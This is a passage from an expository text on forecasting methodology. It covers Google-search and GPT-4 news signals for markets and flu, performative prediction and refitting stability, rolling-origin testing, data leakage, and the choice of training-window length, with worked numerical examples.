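In Science News' *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves*, Preis warned that once enough people knew about the signal, it could become useless or people might even manipulate it. *Quantifying the semantics of search behavior before stock market moves*, a follow-up by the same group and Chester Curme, found historical links between searches about business and politics and later market moves, but that the searches' predictive value had recently diminished. The researchers suggested that automated trading systems might have started using internet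 data. If the original signal was real, this would be the effect that McLean and Pontiff describe.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, give reasons to doubt that it was. They judged each search term by its t-statistic:

t = (average return / standard deviation of returns) × √(number of returns)

For a useless term, t behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. "Debt" had the highest t of the 98 terms, at 2.3, followed by "color", at 2.2, which received no comment. A t of 2.3 is unremarkable here because the best of 98 useless terms should reach about 2.5, or somewhat less if the terms overlap.

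Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed then ran nearly the same rule on 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, using it to trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. "Bone cancer" and "Shelby GT 500" both reached 2.4, and the arcade game "Moon Patrol" reached 2.7. With this fund, "debt" was no longer among the three best financial terms.

Some of the original choices also relied on information from the future. Preis's team took words from *Financial Times* issues published as late as 2011 and used them to simulate trades back to 2004. Google Trends was not reliably available before August 2008, so nobody could have made the earlier trades. The simulation also had no out-of-sample period and left out trading costs. With 104 trades a year at 0.02 percent each, these costs come to about 2 percent a year, or roughly a fifth of the profit.

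Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed leave open the possibility that search data is useful. The financial terms had positive t-statistics more often than chance would suggest. A more sophisticated system with other search terms and assets also gave promising results, which they call preliminary. But that system depends on a new choice of "suitable" terms and assets, so its results need an out-of-sample test as much as the original results did.

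The months between the end of the data and publication are little help in judging a single search term, because it has only its own record, whereas McLean and Pontiff could average over 97 predictors. If "debt" had been as profitable as it looked over eight years, a two-year test would on average give a t-statistic of 2.3 × √(2/8), or about 1.2, so a real signal could easily fail. When one signal stops working soon after publication, as may also have happened with forecasts of the Dow Jones index from Twitter mood, we cannot tell from the failure alone whether trading on the signal removed the profit or the signal never worked.

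### Language models that read the news

More recent signals come from using language models to classify news headlines. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The latest version of their paper, from October 2025, covers 4,123 American stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. They chose this period because the model's training data ended in September 2021, so that data could not include the prices being predicted.

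GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of a stock portfolio's first price reaction to overnight news on about 93 percent of days. Traders could not profit from this because prices had already moved when the market opened. But prices kept drifting in the same direction for another day or two. Buying stocks with good overnight news at the opening and shorting those with bad news earned an average of 0.34 percent on the first day, before trading costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs could exploit this drift.

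The profits declined over the period. The annualised Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) was:

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang link the decline to the spread of language models, which let more investors understand the news quickly. They call the evidence suggestive and acknowledge that changing market conditions may also have contributed.

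The standard errors in the table come from a common approximation, 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. The first and last ratios differ by 5.3, about two standard errors of the difference, so the ratio probably did decline. Between 2022 and 2024 it fell by 2.5, which is only about 1.3 standard errors.

The timing also fits the explanation poorly. The largest fall, from 6.54 to 3.68, came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT launched only in November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite a study that found that asset managers such as hedge funds sharply increased their use of generative AI in 2022, but this could explain the fall only if much of the increase came early in the year. Running an older news-reading method over the same months would help test the explanation. If language models caused the decline, it should be steepest for the headlines that only the better models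 understand. If the older method's profits fell just as fast on easy headlines, changing market conditions would be a more likely cause.

### Manipulating the signal

Once money depends on a forecast, people have a reason to alter its inputs. In Perdomo and colleagues' lending example, applicants learn what the bank's model rewards and change the number of credit lines they have open, without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, if funds were known to trade on the tone of tweets, a shareholder could post cheerful messages about the company.

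The harm from manipulation depends on whether all applicants do it equally. If every applicant's score rises by 10 points, the ranking stays the same, and the bank can correct the error by refitting the constant in its equation. If some applicants manipulate heavily and others not at all, the score contains less information, and refitting cannot recover it. For example, if manipulation adds random variation as large as the honest variation in a signal, the best refitted weight on the signal is half the old one, and even with that weight the signal explains only half as much of the outcome as before.

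Historical data usually contain little of this manipulation, because nobody had a reason to attempt it before the signal was in use. Company press releases made up more than two thirds of the headlines that GPT-4 scored, and companies choose their wording carefully. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.96 for press releases and 2.23 for articles by journalists, a small difference that may have causes other than wording. This shows that GPT-4's scores worked fairly well despite ordinary corporate optimism, but the result may not hold for press releases that companies had tested on GPT-4 before publishing them.

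### Why refitting may not restore accuracy

The usual response to a change in the data is to refit the model. When the forecasts themselves cause the change, each refit causes another one. Perdomo and colleagues describe this by letting the distribution of the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises when people act on that model's forecasts. A refit chooses

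θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θ_t)

The new model suits the world that the old model created, but once people start using the new model, that world changes again.

In the simplest case the model is a single number, the forecast f, and people's reactions shift the average outcome in proportion to it:

average outcome = 10 + b × f

An analyst who refits by taking the average of the latest outcomes gets a new forecast of 10 + b × f each time. Starting from a forecast of 0, the results for three values of b are:

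| | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second refit | 15 | 5 | −2 |
| Third refit | 17.5 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| Fourth refit | 18.75 | 6.25 | −4.88 |
| Forecast that would match its own outcome | 20 | 6.67 | 4.55 |

With b = 0.5, as when a bank's pessimism leads to more defaults, the forecasts climb towards 20. At 20 the average outcome is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so another refit changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With b = −0.5 the forecasts swing above and below the stable value but converge on it. With b = −1.2 people overreact, and the swings grow. The gap between the forecast and the average outcome that follows it rises from 10 to 12, 14.4 and 17.28, even though each refit matched the latest data perfectly.

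The distance from the stable value is multiplied by b at every refit, so it shrinks only if b is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. Repeated refitting converges if

ε < γ / β

where ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β limits how abruptly the slope of that measure can change. For squared error γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1, as in the example. They also show that refitting can fail to converge when the condition does not hold. In one of their examples the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, much as a road might clear whenever drivers hear that it will be jammed. The refitted forecasts then alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

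More frequent refitting would not help in such cases. With b = −1.2, an analyst who refits every week instead of every month reaches the large errors sooner, provided people react within the week. Smaller adjustments can help. If the analyst moves the forecast only halfway to the new average each time, the forecasts go from 0 to 5, 4.5 and 4.55, which is the stable value to two decimal places. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes more general methods that slow retraining and prevent large jumps between models. Halfway steps still fail if b is 1.2, because each forecast drives the outcome further in the same direction and the forecasts grow without limit.

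Even a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts heads with 75 percent probability, and heads come up 75 percent of the time. Another model forecasts 83 percent and pushes the true frequency up to 77 percent. Its forecasts are too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the coin has become easier to predict. A good score can therefore partly reflect the forecaster's influence, which is a problem if the outcome is something like loan defaults.

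These results assume that people react to a given model in the same way whenever it is in use. Stock traders probably do not, because more of them learn about a predictor each year, and b itself therefore drifts. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting such self-caused change as a separate problem from detecting ordinary concept drift. Forecasters who control who receives their forecasts can measure the reaction directly with an experiment. Suppose a police force produces burglary forecasts for 200 similar districts but gives commanders only a random half of them. The forecasts average 20 burglaries per district in both halves. If districts average 20 burglaries where commanders did not receive the forecasts and 14 where they did, then the model was accurate and acting on it prevented about six burglaries per district. An analyst who saw only the districts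 where commanders received forecasts would conclude that the model's forecasts were 43 percent too high and would refit it.

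## Rolling-origin testing step by step

An analyst can use rolling-origin evaluation to see how a forecasting method performs when conditions change. They pick an earlier date, make a forecast using only the data available then, compare it with what happened, and repeat from a slightly later date. The test cannot include the reactions that forecasts cause once people use them, but it does expose the method to any drift or structural break in the test period.

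Rolling-origin testing has several names. Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description to 1972 and note that some forecasters call it time series cross-validation. Financial analysts call it walk-forward testing. Researchers who work with data streams call it prequential (predictive sequential) evaluation, because they use each observation first to test the model and then to train it.

The simpler alternative is to train the model once and forecast the whole test period from a single origin. For one series, this gives only one forecast at each horizon, and the score depends heavily on where the origin falls. For example, if a retailer tests a sales model from the end of November, the score mainly reflects how well the model forecasts Christmas sales.

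### The procedure

1. Choose the first forecast origin, late enough to leave sufficient data for a first fit.
2. Set aside everything that was not available at that origin.
3. Using only the remaining data, choose the input variables and the settings, such as how many past weeks to include.
4. Fit the method on the training window.
5. Forecast the outcome at the horizon that matters in practice.
6. Fit the baseline on the same data, forecast the same outcome, and record both errors.
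7. Move the origin forward and return to step 2, until the data run out.
8. Average the errors of the method and of the baseline, and compare them.

The baseline needs the same treatment as the method. If the analyst refits the method every week but last fitted the baseline five years ago, a lower error for the method may only show that refitting helps.

*Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends making each test period as long as the forecast horizon and matching the training window to the one the deployed system will use. It also recommends that the test periods cover at least a month for data recorded more often than daily. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, supports using many origins rather than one because they cover seasonal shifts and changes in level that a single test period could miss.

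Step 3 usually takes the most work. Schneider, van Gool and colleagues (2020) carried it out in full for the Netherlands in *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*. They used Google searches to estimate the weekly rate of flu-like illness during the 2017–18 season, assuming that official figures arrive four weeks late. They started with 20 search terms, such as "griep" (flu), and added their squares and pairwise products, for a total of 230 candidate variables.

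To choose among these, they used lasso regression, which minimises

squared errors + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer variables in the equation. Schneider's team chose λ by running a second rolling-origin test inside the training data. They fitted the equation on the first 52 weeks, predicted the next four, added a week, and continued to the end of the training data. They repeated this for 100 values of λ and kept the one whose largest error was smallest, because a large overestimate could look like the start of an epidemic. Then they fitted the equation with that λ on all the training data and estimated the four missing weeks. They repeated the whole procedure for each of the 52 weeks of the test, for a total of more than 900,000 fits.

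The average error for the current week was 1.40 consultations per 10,000 people, in a season that peaked at 16.97. The largest miss, 6.36, came at the peak. Each week's equation kept only three to five of the 230 variables, and "griep" always had the most weight. However, the study skips step 6. It compares the estimates with the official figures but not with a baseline, so we can't tell how much better they were than repeating the last available figure.

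### Leaks

A leak is any way later data can influence a forecast. Moving the origin forward does not prevent all leaks by itself, although *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) lists the removal of leakage among the advantages of walk-forward testing. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that rolling-origin tests are prone to leaks because test data keep passing into the training set and outsiders can rarely check the code. Many leaks also happen before testing begins, when the analyst prepares the whole series at once.

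**Variables chosen on the full sample.** Suppose an analyst ranks 1,000 search terms by their correlation with flu over 2010–2020, keeps the best 20, and then runs a rolling-origin test from 2015 onward. Every refit uses only past data, but the 20 terms were chosen using data from the years being forecast. The rule for trading on Google searches had this flaw, because some of its words came from newspapers printed years after the simulated trades.

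The Dutch study may have a mild version of the same problem. Its candidate search terms came from Google's list of searches related to "griep". That list included "griep 2018", so the list probably reflected searches made during the test season. Schneider and colleagues dropped all terms containing a year, but the other candidates came from the same list. The effect is probably small, because most of the model's weight was on a word that anyone would have chosen in advance.

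**Scaling with later data.** Google Trends rescales each download to its highest value, so unusually low early values show that a peak comes later. This doesn't help a simple linear equation fitted to one series, because its coefficient adjusts to any constant factor. But a flexible model trained on hundreds of series could learn that the low ones are going to rise. Schneider's team standardised their variables by calculating the scaling from the training weeks and then applying it to the test weeks, but they could not rule out that the earlier Google data already contained some information from later weeks.

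**Smoothing across the forecast origin** can make a model appear to forecast pure noise quite well. Suppose an analyst replaces each day's value in a noise series with the average of that day, the day before and the day after. Today's smoothed value then includes a third of tomorrow's original value, and the correlation between the two is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the average covered only today and the two previous days, the correlation would be zero.

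More elaborate methods that split a series into slow and fast components have the same problem. Adding one observation at the end can change the components at earlier dates, so the inputs for a 2015 forecast depend on later data. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 published studies that decomposed the entire series before dividing it into training and test data. In *VMDNet*, a study of electricity demand, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain that dividing the data first only partly solves this, because each block is still decomposed as a whole and extends beyond most of the forecast origins in it. They decompose each input window separately, using only the values up to that window's forecast origin.

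**A forecast can use only inputs known at the origin.** Suppose a series has the values 1 to 10, the origin is period 7, and the analyst wants forecasts for periods 8, 9 and 10. A spreadsheet can fill in the "previous value" for period 9, but that is the value for period 8, which isn't known at the origin. *An interpretable time series machine learning method for varying forecast and nowcast*, a study of disease monitoring from wastewater, uses a small example like this one. It adds that the rule differs between nowcasts, where the outside signal is available beyond the last known outcome, and true forecasts, where it isn't.

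How much a leak distorts the measured error depends on the design of the test. In the temperature forecasts of *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, the leak from overlapping inputs made the error look up to 20.5 percent lower under ten-fold cross-validation, but usually less than 5 percent lower when the data were split once in time order. Data revisions can also cause leaks. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) attribute an 11 percent gain in COVID-19 forecasts to corrected figures that were unavailable at the forecast origin.

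Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed suggest an easy way to find programming errors. The analyst replaces the signal with random numbers and runs the test again, then does the same with the outcome. If the forecasts still look good, information is leaking into them. The analyst has to substitute the random numbers before any selection or smoothing, or the check will miss leaks in those steps.

Another kind of hindsight is harder to remove, because a rolling-origin test keeps later data away from the model but the analyst still knows which methods became successful. A method invented in 2013 may find patterns in 1990s data that nobody at the time had the computers or statistics to find. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed call this tool bias, and they think it partly explains why simulated trading profits are often very good in the 1980s and 1990s and less impressive after about 2003.

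### A worked example

Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x in periods 1 to 6 and y = x from period 7 on, and that x is always 10. The outcome is therefore 20 for six periods and 10 afterwards. An analyst estimates the slope by averaging y/x over the training window and multiplies it by x to get the next forecast. The forecasts for periods 7 to 12 are:

| Period | Outcome | Fixed fit on periods 1–6 | Expanding window | Rolling window of four |
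|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 11 | 10 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 10.0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

In period 8, for example, the expanding window holds six ratios of 2 and one ratio of 1, so the slope is 13/7, or 1.86, and the forecast is 18.6. The rolling window holds three ratios of 2 and one of 1, which gives a slope of 1.75. By period 11, the rolling window has dropped all the ratios of 2, so its forecasts are exact.

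All three approaches miss period 7 by 10. At that origin, every observation comes from the old relationship, so refitting more often would not prevent the miss. A test that ended at period 6 would have shown no error for any of them.

The baseline, which repeats the last outcome, also misses period 7 by 10 but is then right every time, so its mean absolute error is 1.7. It beats even the rolling window because x never changes and so adds no information to the last outcome. If x jumped between 5 and 20, the last outcome would predict the next one poorly, and the fitted slopes might be useful.

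### Testing an equation or a procedure

The fixed fit's error of 10 measures how well one equation, y = 2x, forecasts. The error of 4.2 from refitting measures a procedure, which is to average the last four ratios each period and multiply the result by x. The six forecasts made this way used slopes of 2, 1.75, 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 1, so their error can't be assigned to any single equation.

The refitting schedule determines what a good score is evidence for. Suppose an analyst runs a rolling-origin test with weekly refits, gets a low error, and then puts the latest equation on a website and leaves it unchanged for three years. The test provides almost no evidence about the equation's accuracy over those three years.

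The test should also refit the model on the same schedule that its users will. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that users of machine-learning models often feed new data into a trained model and retrain it only occasionally, because training is slow. For such a system, step 4 should happen at only some of the origins. A rolling-origin test with no refitting is still useful because it shows how one equation performs from many starting points.

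Human decisions are harder to replay. Google redesigned its flu model after it missed the 2009 pandemic, and no algorithm could have specified that redesign in advance. If an analyst expects to drop a search term whenever it looks odd, the test needs a written rule for what counts as odd. Otherwise the test evaluates a different procedure from the one the analyst will use.

Both tests are worth running. In the example, the gap between 10 and 4.2 shows that the relationship changed and that refitting recovered part of the lost accuracy. If the two scores had been equal, the analyst could have skipped refitting.

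### Flu nowcasts refitted on 4 to 32 weeks of data

In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat applied weekly refitting to Google's flu estimates from January 2010 to September 2013, a period that includes the winter when Google's overestimates were worst. They tested whether the estimates improved on official flu figures, which arrive one week late.

The baseline was an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its past values and past prediction errors, converting the series to week-to-week changes first if necessary. Each week, Preis and Moat took a short window of preceding weeks, used an automatic procedure to choose how many past values and errors to include, fitted the model, and estimated the current week's value. They did the same with Google's estimate as an extra input. The form of both models could therefore change every week, as steps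 3 and 6 require.

They repeated the test with windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. Adding Google's estimates reduced the mean absolute error by 52.7 percent with the shortest window and by 16.0 percent with the longest. It would be natural to conclude that the search data work best with a four-week window, but the median errors (in percentage points of doctor visits) show otherwise:

| Window | Baseline, median error | With Google, median error | Cut in median error | Cut in mean error |
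|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 | 40% | 52.7% |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 | 27% | not reported |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 | 21% | 21.3% |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 | 29% | 16.0% |

The four-week window gave the worst nowcasts with Google's data. Its percentage cut in error was large because its baseline was weak, with a median error of 0.137 compared with about 0.095 for the longer windows. Four observations are hardly enough to fit a model of past flu, so almost any extra information would have helped. The 32-week window had a much stronger baseline and the smallest percentage cut in mean error, but its typical nowcast was the most accurate of the four windows.

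A percentage improvement therefore means little without the baseline's own error. A fairer comparison might use each method's best window, which gives an error of 0.094 for the baseline and 0.067 with Google's data, a cut of 29 percent. That figure involves some hindsight because the windows are chosen after the scores are known. But the conclusion that the searches helped doesn't depend on the choice of window, since Google's data lowered the median error at every window length and all four differences were statistically significant.

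The median error fell more with the 32-week window than with the 16-week window, but the mean error fell less. A few large misses could explain this, since they affect the mean much more than the median. A 32-week window could produce such misses because it is slow to correct an input that has started to run too high.

Two features of the data make the test less realistic. First, Preis and Moat used official figures as revised by December 2013. The revisions affect both models, so they matter more for the size of the errors than for the comparison. Second, Google's series switched to a new algorithm in August 2013, which affects only the last few weeks.

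### ARGO: reselecting the search terms

Preis and Moat refitted the weight on Google's estimate, but they had to accept the estimate itself, with its fixed list of searches. A model called ARGO goes one step further back and refits the weight on each search term. Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), use the equation

y_t = μ + α₁y_{t−1} + … + α₅₂y_{t−52} + β₁X_{1,t} + … + β₁₀₀X_{100,t} + error

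Here y is the official flu rate on a logit scale, and its 52 past values capture recent levels and the time of year. The X variables are the log search volumes of 100 search terms. The training window is the latest 104 weeks. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with 153 coefficients and 104 observations, so Yang and colleagues used a lasso penalty, as in the Dutch study. On average, only 14 of the 100 search terms had a nonzero weight in a given week.

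They chose the 100 candidate search terms using only data from before the forecast period. For forecasts from April 2009 to May 2010, they used Google Correlate to find the terms that best matched flu data up to March 28, 2009. Some matched only by coincidence, such as "college basketball standings" and "aloha ski", and the penalty usually removed these. For all later forecasts, they used a second list based on data up to May 22, 2010, which consisted mostly of genuine flu searches. They also compared different forms of the penalty on data from before April 2009, so the test period did not influence that choice.

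The test ran from March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each method's mean absolute error as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's official figure. A value below 1 means the method beat that baseline. Each week, Yang and colleagues refitted the models in the first three columns on the same two-year window.

| Period | ARGO | Past three weeks plus Flu Trends | Past three weeks only | Flu Trends alone |
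|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2010–11 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 2011–12 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 3.28 |
| 2012–13 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 5.03 |
| 2013–14 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 2014–15 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

ARGO beat the last-value baseline in every season, which is a much stronger result than a good average, since one exceptional winter could produce a good average. Yang and colleagues estimate that the model using three past weeks plus Flu Trends had 2.17 times ARGO's mean squared error, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.23 to 4.53. They describe this as twice the accuracy, though ARGO's typical error was about a third smaller.

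The second column shows how weekly refitting can fail. Google's Flu Trends estimates began to run too high in 2011, and in 2011–12 the model that included them did worse than the same model without them. The model's weight on the estimates was based on the two preceding years, when they had been fairly good. The same failure occurs in period 7 of the worked example, but here it lasted a winter.

ARGO had the same problem on a smaller scale. When the pandemic began in spring 2009, its seasonal terms kept the estimate too low, and the next refit shifted weight from past flu activity to current searches. A surge of searches also distorted its estimates at the peak of the 2012–13 season. Its estimated peak was off by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends.

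ARGO uses both 52 past values and individual search terms, while the model without searches uses only three past values, so some of ARGO's advantage may come from seasonal information in the longer history. Comparing ARGO with a version that has no search terms, refitted on the same 104 weeks, would settle this, but Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their results are good evidence that the whole procedure kept working for six years, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from Google search data.

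### How well does a replay predict future accuracy?

Cerqueira and colleagues got the best error estimates for the nonstationary series they tested by keeping the data in time order, but standard prequential evaluation was not the most accurate of the time-ordered procedures.

In one of their prequential schemes, they cut the series into ten blocks, trained on the first and tested on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on. The best scheme overall was repeated holdout, in which they chose ten origins at random, trained on the 60 percent of the series before each origin, and tested on the 10 percent after it. A likely reason is that the first prequential model trains on only a tenth of the series, and its large errors count as much in the average as those of the last model, which trains on nine tenths. The average therefore overstates the error to expect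 from the final, well-trained model. Starting the first origin later reduces this problem but leaves fewer test periods.

This kind of bias matters less when the goal is to choose between models, because a test that overstates every model's error by 10 percent still ranks them correctly. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) therefore treats choosing a model and estimating its error as separate questions.

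In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič and colleagues studied classifiers, programs that here label tweets as negative, neutral or positive. These classifiers don't forecast anything, but many social signals are built from their labels, and a signal will drift if its classifier becomes less accurate. Native speakers labelled almost 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages. For each language, the researchers trained a classifier on the first 10,000 tweets, then on the first 20,000, and so on, each time measuring its true performance on the next 10,000. This gave 138 cases in which they could compare performance estimated beforehand with true performance.

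The performance score was 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most true scores were between 0.2 and 0.55. Random cross-validation overstated the score by a median of 0.046. Cross-validation on contiguous blocks of tweets overstated it by only 0.009 to 0.013. Three schemes that always tested on later tweets understated it by 0.020 to 0.031. The scheme that trained on two thirds of each sample instead of nine tenths understated it the most.

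Blocked cross-validation came slightly closer to the true score than testing in time order, and Mozetič and colleagues found no significant difference between the best versions of each. This qualifies the case for rolling origins. But the true score came from the tweets immediately after the training data, and the researchers did not examine how performance falls over longer periods or how often a classifier needs retraining, which are the main questions for a signal that has to last for years.

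Their Portuguese data show how far off any such estimate can be. Over the first four test sets, the true score rose from 0.34 to 0.43. It dropped to 0.18 in the fifth and took four more sets to get back above 0.38. The researchers attributed the instability to a radical shift in what people were tweeting about. An estimate made just before the drop could use only the earlier tweets, however the analyst split them.

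Rolling through more of the past helps only if the past contains such shifts. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* points out that a walk-forward test follows a single historical path, so a method can overfit to the order in which events happened. For example, weekly refits over one flu season produce 52 scores, all from the same winter. An analyst who adjusts the method after each run until those scores look good has fitted it to that winter, even if every forecast used only past data.

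## Window length and how often to refit

An analyst who refits a method at every forecast origin still has to choose how far back the training data should go. The flu studies used windows from 4 to 104 weeks. A longer window averages out more noise, but its oldest data may reflect a relationship that no longer holds.

### When old data help

Suppose the mean of a series shifted by d some time ago. The analyst has m observations since the shift, adds k observations from before it, and estimates the current mean by averaging them all. Each old observation is off by d on average, and the old ones make up k/(m + k) of the data, so they bias the estimate by kd/(m + k). If the noise in each observation is independent and has variance s², the variance of the average is s²/(m + k). The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

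error = (kd / (m + k))² + s² / (m + k)

Adding old data raises the first term and lowers the second. With s = 1 and m = 10, the errors are:

| Old observations used | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| 90 | 0.042 | 0.213 | 0.820 |

Discarding all data from before a break is often a mistake. In this example, adding a single old observation lowers the error for any shift up to about 1.05. For a shift of 0.5, adding three old observations lowers the error, but adding 90 raises it substantially. For a shift of 0.2, using the long history gives a much lower error.

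Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best window length for this case. In the notation used here it is

m / (1 − s²/(2md²))

which gives 12.5 observations when d = 0.5. If the shift is smaller than s/√(2m), or about 0.22 in the example, the error keeps falling as the window grows, so the analyst should use the whole history.

The choice of window affects forecast error less than the table suggests, because the next outcome is itself noisy. With that noise included, the squared forecast error for a shift of 0.5 is 1.100 with no old data, 1.090 with three old observations, and 1.213 with all 90. Compared with keeping three, dropping all the old data raises the error by less than 1 percent, while keeping all of it raises the error by about 11 percent.

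Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend the argument to regression equations. They show that data from before a break are more useful when the coefficients changed only slightly and when few observations have arrived since the break. The older data are also more useful if the noise increased at the break, because the earlier observations are then more precise.

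### Choosing where the window starts

These calculations assume that the analyst knows when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated what happens when the analyst has to estimate both. In samples of 100 observations with a break at observation 25, a statistical test put a large break at observation 24 on average but a small one at 16, probably because runs in which the test found no break counted as zero. When a large break came at observation 75, the average estimate was 62, so a window that started at the estimated date still contained many observations from before the break.

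They compared several ways to choose the starting point. The simplest uses only the data after the estimated break, and it did well when the break was large. Another method also estimates the size of the break and uses a formula like the one above to calculate the best window. Its errors were usually slightly larger, because a poor estimate of the size led to a poor choice of window. So the theory is right that some old data help, but an analyst who tries to calculate exactly how much to include may do worse than one who uses only the data after the break.

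Another method chooses a starting date for the training window without estimating when the break occurred. It sets aside the most recent part of the training data, tries many starting dates, and keeps the one that forecasts the set-aside data best. After the series became less persistent (the weight on its previous value fell from 0.9 to 0.7), this method did nearly as well as methods that used the true break date. When there was no break, it raised the squared error by only 2 or 3 percent. It compared best with the other methods when the break came in the middle of the sample. When the break came at observation 75, the latest starting date it could try was observation 65, because later observations were needed for the set-aside data and the minimum amount of data for fitting. Every window it could choose therefore included some data from before the break.

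*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a stability test that rejects a long window if its estimate fits the recent data much worse than a short window's. In one example, the mean shifts by d halfway through 500 observations, and the test compares the average of all 500 with the average of the last 250. The shift contributes about d²/4 to the squared gap between the two averages. If the noise variance is 1, chance alone produces a squared gap of about 0.002. A shift of 0.5 raises it to about 0.06, which is easy to detect. A shift of 0.1 raises it only to about 0.0045, which a test would probably miss. Missing it would hardly matter, because the expected squared error of the estimated mean is 0.0045 with the long window and 0.0040 with the short one.

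In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (2014), Inoue, Jin and Rossi assume that the coefficients change smoothly, rather than in the sudden breaks considered so far. They prove that the best window length is then proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the whole history, so a history eight times as long needs a window only four times as long. The rule doesn't give the length itself, because the constant of proportionality depends on how fast the coefficients change.

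One practical procedure for choosing the window length begins by testing whether the regression coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, the analyst uses all the data. Otherwise, the analyst estimates the coefficients' current values by fitting a line through their recent movement, and makes a forecast from those values. The analyst then picks the window whose ordinary regression gives the closest forecast to that one.

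Inoue and colleagues applied this to US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, and compared it with the usual fixed window of 40 quarters. Growth forecasts often improved, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. Inflation forecasts hardly improved at short horizons, probably because the coefficients in those equations were fairly stable. The procedure also did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Inoue and colleagues point to an outlier in that period, which a method designed for smooth change cannot handle. Another weakness is that the procedure picks one window for the whole equation, even if one coefficient drifts quickly and another stays constant.

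*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) extends the procedure to models that first compress many series into a few common factors. In its simulations with breaks or smooth change, the selected windows could cut the root mean squared error by at least 28 percent compared with using the full sample. When nothing changed, they did almost as well as the full sample. The gains are much larger than those for US growth, but the simulations used the kinds of change that the method is meant to handle, and they compared it with the full sample rather than a sensible fixed window.

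A window that gives good forecasts can still give poor estimates of their uncertainty. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) points out that short windows before the financial crisis contained only calm years, so the models fitted to them understated the risk. The paper also suggests that the full sample may be best for choosing a model's variables, even when a shorter one is better for estimating their coefficients. It concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window.

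### Averaging and down-weighting

An analyst who can't tell which window is best can use several and average the forecasts. Recent observations appear in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so averaging gives old data less weight without the analyst having to choose a cut-off. Pesaran and Pick (2010) prove in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* that after a single shift in the mean, this average is less biased than a forecast from the longest window alone.

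Exponential down-weighting reduces the weight of each observation by a fixed proportion each period. An observation *a* periods old gets a weight proportional to γᵃ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, an observation loses half its weight in about 13 periods.

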